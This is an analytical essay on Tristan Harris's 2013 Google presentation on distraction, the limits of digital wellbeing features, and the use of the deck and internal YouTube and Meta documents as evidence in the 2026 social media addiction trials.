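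It is still uncertain whether the effects of wellbeing tools last. The newest review, *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the field's substantial gaps, along with which people and devices the tools suit.

The people in these trials also agreed to take part, whereas most phone owners never look for such a tool. In a 2019 study that Google commissioned, one person in three had changed or tried to change their use of technology because of unwanted effects, and more than 80% of those people found doing so helpful. Some of the other two-thirds were presumably happy with their use, but an optional tool does nothing for those who weren't.

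### Easy gestures and repentant insiders

Luke Stark, who studies the social and ethical effects of computing, has criticised wellbeing features as easy gestures. The criticism fits most of what Google shipped in 2018. A dashboard costs little to build and does not change the apps it measures. If few people set a timer, the company loses hardly any viewing time, and it can still tell critics that the tools exist.

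Harris was not addressing Stark, but he offered a reply when he told Newton that the features were "baby steps" on a 10,000-step road and that it was important to celebrate them. An easy gesture can also do some good, and 22 minutes a day is worth having. But eight years later Google had added few features that would cost it much. The small steps may have relieved the pressure for larger ones, or the larger steps may have been harder to design. Lunder's account of the screen-time reminders suggests that some of them were.

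Farrell objected to the campaigners. She had spent years on the non-profit side of technology, and she argued that former executives who turn against their old employers get book deals, funding and TED talks, while people who opposed those companies from the start do not. She had in mind Harris, Williams and people like McNamee. She thought others deserved more attention, including Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein of Privacy International. She also saw a moral hazard, because people have little reason to do the right thing from the beginning if they can take the money first and be forgiven later.

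She made this case without much hostility, saying she was "thrilled" that Harris was exposing his former employer's techniques and wishing him well. Her 2020 follow-up, *Story ate the world. I'm biting back*, added that the executives skip the part of the biblical story in which the prodigal son hits rock bottom in a pigsty before he goes home.

Harris fits this pattern less well than most. He objected in 2013, while Google was paying him and before criticism of the industry was fashionable, and later spent his own money on the campaign. The moral hazard also seems small, since few people probably joined Google planning to denounce it later. Former insiders can also describe how companies make decisions, which outsiders have to infer.

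But none of this answers her complaint about attention. Journalists and funders can listen to only so many people, and they listened to Harris largely because he had spent years at Google.

Farrell also worried that leaving the story to people who share responsibility for the problem would "artificially narrow the possibilities for where we go next". That describes the deck quite well, because Harris was a designer and treated distraction as something better designers could fix. Someone who had spent those years working on privacy law might have started with the advertising business. The Center did take up regulation and business models later, but the features of 2018 came from treating distraction as a design problem.

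## Does the case show that insiders cannot change a company?

In 2019 Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had tried to change Google from the inside, "but I failed because companies don't have the right incentive to change." He said that only outside pressure, from policymakers, shareholders, the media and advertisers, could create the conditions for real change.

The lesson combines three claims:

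1. The changes Harris wanted would have cost Google money.
2. He failed for that reason, and not because of what he asked for or the position he asked from.
3. Employees cannot change what makes a company money, but outsiders can.

Documents that emerged in court in 2026 support the claim about money, at least for YouTube. The evidence is more mixed on why Harris failed and on whether outsiders can succeed without help from insiders.

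### YouTube's targets

In 2012 YouTube set itself a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of one billion hours of watch time a day by 2016, nearly six times the roughly 175 million hours people were then watching. It presented the goal to staff on 18 March 2013, a few weeks after Harris sent out the deck, and included autoplay among the features meant to lengthen each visit. These details come from *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by one of the lawyers who won the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube.

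YouTube had set the goal the year before the deck, so it was not a reply to Harris. If anything, that makes it better evidence for him. When he asked Google to take up less of people's time, one of its largest divisions had already committed to a target it could meet only if people watched more. Anyone at YouTube who agreed with him would have had to argue against the measure their own managers were using.

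Later documents support the same conclusion. In February 2016, about two months after Harris left by Bosker's date, the team behind the main YouTube app wrote on a slide that it aspired to be "Addictive" and that the app "should compel users to come back more and more often." A 2019 strategy paper described driving more frequent daily use as "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing", according to *YouTube* (2026), a selection of court exhibits by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group.

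Google replies that such excerpts are old and cherry-picked. Their age hardly matters here, because the question is what Google wanted while Harris worked there. The selection matters more. The Tech Oversight Project concludes from the 2019 paper that YouTube "chose usage over health", but the group's own earlier list of exhibits, *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), describes the same paper as a discussion of how to improve wellbeing, particularly among the young. The next words in the excerpt are about a "zero-sum trade-off for user attention", which refers to comments and suggested videos competing with each other on a phone screen. So the paper is good evidence that employees saw a conflict between wellbeing and daily use, but the excerpt leaves out what management did about it.

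Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, defended the billion-hour goal in court. He testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people value, and that endless scrolling is a sign that its recommendations have failed, according to AFP's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (The Star, 2026). Goodrow may well believe this. People tend to watch more of what they like, so a manager can treat watch time as a rough measure of value. But an evening someone regretted can add as much watch time as one they enjoyed, and Harris cared about that difference.

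All of this evidence concerns YouTube, but Harris worked on Gmail and asked mainly for changes to notifications, email and the browser. By his own account, Gmail had no goal of increasing the time people spent on it, and neither Lanier nor the Tech Oversight Project describes such a goal for Gmail or for Android's notifications. Incentives explain very well why YouTube would have ignored the presentation, but less well why Gmail kept sending notifications.

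### Other reasons the deck might have failed

Messina blamed Google's preoccupation with Facebook. Newton reported that Messina compared Harris's request to running a potato sack race backwards "with a water buffalo chained to your back". Facebook was apparently just as preoccupied with Google. Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president, testified that Zuckerberg called a "lockdown" over competition with Google. A lockdown was Zuckerberg's way of telling the whole company what mattered most, and he never called one over users' safety in Boland's eleven years there.

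This explanation partly overlaps with the incentive explanation, but it makes a different prediction. If the trouble was a rivalry that happened to peak in 2013, resistance should have eased as the rivalry faded. To some extent it did, since Google announced the phone features in 2018, when it was already winding down Google+. If the trouble was the advertising business itself, Google should have accepted changes that cost it little revenue and kept resisting those that cost it more. This second prediction fits somewhat better, because most of what Google released was optional.

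Harris also asked for little that a product team could build. Newton notes that he mostly made no recommendations about specific features and instead asked Google to think harder about how it designed things. A manager could agree with that without changing any product plans. Harris's role also allowed him to persuade people but not overrule them.

YouTube's wellbeing staff offer a partial test, since they made more specific suggestions than Harris did. In February 2018 a slide presentation on autoplay concluded that it could be disrupting people's sleep, and that limiting it at night might help. In August 2021 YouTube announced that it would turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. This was a real change, but it came three and a half years later, covered only minors, and arrived just before a British code on children's data took effect. The specific suggestions probably contributed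 to the change, though regulators may have contributed more.

Other suggestions failed. Staff wrote in a 2021 document that they had looked into a feature to help with late-night use, but it "just wasn't as high a ROI" as other projects. The Tech Oversight Project takes this to mean that protecting children's sleep was not profitable enough. Product managers also use "return on investment" for the benefit they expect from a given amount of engineering time, so the phrase may not refer to profit. On either reading, a project with no measured benefit would struggle against one that adds watch time, and a comment in the same document suggests that staff were not measuring wellbeing: "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?"

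The commenters also noted that people had to go into the settings to find most of YouTube's wellbeing tools. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made the same complaint about Instagram at a separate trial in August 2026. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Most people will not turn the setting on," and reports that he compared such settings to an air bag that the driver has to switch on for every trip.

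More authority might not have helped Harris either. In May 2020 Facebook's vice president of product design wrote to Zuckerberg to oppose lifting a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and told him that one of her teenage daughters had been in hospital twice, in part for body dysmorphia. The company lifted the ban anyway. Béjar testified that he took data on harm to Zuckerberg and got no response. Lanier chose these examples to make Meta look bad, and they come from a different company, but they suggest that a more senior position would not have been enough.

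### Ethics staff at other companies

In *Owning Ethics*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019) describe much the same difficulties among people in jobs like Harris's. They interviewed "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies make responsible for ethical questions. These employees have to answer outside criticism of the industry while working within its assumptions, including the assumption that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. In practice, they look for improvements that the business can afford.

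In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) found that the people they interviewed struggled to get ethics prioritised in companies organised around product launches. The interviewees also found it hard to express ethical aims in the metrics those companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. As a result, anyone who raised a concern took a personal risk.

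This matches Harris's experience closely, including his fear that Google would fire him. It also complicates his lesson, because launch schedules and reorganisations would get in the way of an ethicist even where the ethical choice cost the company no money, which may be what happened with Gmail. A company could fix some of these problems without changing its business model, for example by measuring regret alongside watch time or by requiring an ethicist's approval before a launch. Interviews with staff who never had that power can't show whether a company would keep such a rule once it began to cost real money.

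### Project Maven

Google's employees did force a change in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Scott Shane and Daisuke Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *The Business of War* that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Pichai that opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". Some employees resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

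The claim that insiders cannot change a company is therefore false if taken literally. But the protesters had several advantages over Harris. They made one demand, which Google could plainly meet or refuse. They acted together, and newspapers covered the dispute as it happened. They could also threaten to leave at a time when machine-learning engineers were hard to replace. Hirschman thought that voice works best when the organisation believes people might exit. Harris had been ready to quit in 2013, but Google could easily do without one product manager.

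The contract was also small by Google's standards, so the company lost little money at first by giving it up. Insiders gradually lost what they had gained as the market for military computing grew. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 Google removed its non-binding pledge about weapons from its principles.

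So Maven supports a weaker version of what Harris told the Senate. Employees can win a particular decision, even one that costs the company some money, but they may not be able to preserve it once the cost goes up. A law or a contract with an outside party would have been harder for the company to get out of.

### The deck in court

The deck later became evidence against Google in the Los Angeles case, which ended on 25 March 2026 with a $6 million verdict for the plaintiff, known in court as Kaley. Half of that was punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports that jurors assigned 30% of the liability to Google and the rest to Meta. If the compensatory half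 divides the same way, YouTube's share of the total is $1.8 million.

Lanier lists the deck as Exhibit 6498 and writes that the court admitted the exhibits she describes. The slides with the billion-hour goal are Exhibit 6497, so her team may have wanted jurors to see the deck's warning next to that goal. The Verge had already published the deck in 2018.

She gives the only detailed account of how the lawyers used the presentation, but in places she goes beyond what Harris wrote. She writes that he gave the example of a "like" that may or may not appear, but in the published transcript, *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*, his examples of variable rewards are refreshing email and scrolling through feeds. She also presents him as warning that products exploited this weakness deliberately. Harris wrote that successful products compete by exploiting people's weaknesses,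 which can happen without anyone intending it. She leaves out the passage about Google's "fortunate incentives", which would have helped the defence.

Her father, Mark Lanier, seems to have borrowed from the deck when he questioned Goodrow. He said that features such as autoplay enticed viewers onto a "treadmill of continuous checking", which is Harris's exact phrase, although AFP did not mention its source. Harris had used it for people who keep checking their messages in case one is important, whereas autoplay has more to do with failing to stop than with checking.

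Lanier dates the deck to 2015, not 2013, and doesn't explain why. The lawyers most likely had a later version of the slides or took the date from the file's last edit. The date matters a little for the legal argument, because a warning from 2013 gave Google two more years to act on it.

The deck could help show that people at Google knew about the risk, but not that YouTube had harmed Kaley, which was the question Google's lawyer focused on. Fortune (2026) reported that he told jurors that about 10,000 pages of her medical records did not contain a "single example" of addiction to YouTube. It's unclear how much weight the jury gave the deck. The 2016 slide with the word "Addictive" was surely worse for YouTube than a critic's presentation.

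### Do outsiders need insiders?

The verdict looks like a success for outside pressure, but so far it is a small one. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, with their arguments to follow, according to ABC News. The verdict sets no precedent by itself. If all of the roughly 1,600 similar cases that Scientific American counts ended the same way, YouTube would owe nearly $3 billion, which might well change its calculations. But they won't all end that way, since a California appeals court has already refused to revive claims by four school districts, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

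Harris does not think damages are enough either. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, he discussed jury verdicts against Meta in California and New Mexico. He called the $375 million that the New Mexico jury awarded a mere cost of doing business, and hoped that courts would order changes to the products, such as an end to autoplay. He also said that all of this was predictable from the incentives he and Raskin laid out in 2013. This gives the deck too much credit, because although Harris described a race for attention in 2013, he thought Google could stay out of it.

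Outsiders can apply some pressure without help from employees. Investigators for New Mexico's attorney general set up profiles of fictitious children and recorded what other users sent them. Such evidence can show that a product is dangerous, but it's much harder to show from outside that managers knew about the danger. To show that, lawyers in New Mexico and California relied on people who worked for the companies. Béjar and Boland testified in Los Angeles. In New Mexico, Raskin testified about inventing infinite scroll, and jurors saw emails in which employees had raised alarms.

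Like Harris, most of those employees had objected and their companies had carried on. But their objections stayed on file, and years later lawyers could use them. Outside pressure in these trials depended on what insiders had written down, whereas Harris treats inside and outside pressure as alternatives and considers only outside pressure effective.

Internal criticism may be less useful as evidence in future. A manager who has seen it become Exhibit 6498 has a reason to discourage people from writing it. James Beser, who runs YouTube's products for children, testified that his team's saved chats had confused junior staff, who would go back and take things out of context. The Tech Oversight Project sees deleting the chats as concealment. Whatever the motive, deleting chats leaves less evidence for a court to find.

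Harris has compared his position at Google with that of the AI laboratory employees who signed a letter in 2026 asking for a slowdown. They face a similar competitive problem, though theirs is probably harder. Harris could argue that search did not depend on wasting people's time, whereas a laboratory that slows down alone risks falling behind the others in building AI. A letter with many signatures is more like the Maven protest than Harris's deck. But the Maven protesters wanted Google to give up one small contract, and a slowdown would affect a laboratory's main business. If Harris is right about incentives, the signatories will have more luck persuading governments than their employers, and governments will listen partly because the signatories work at the laboratories.
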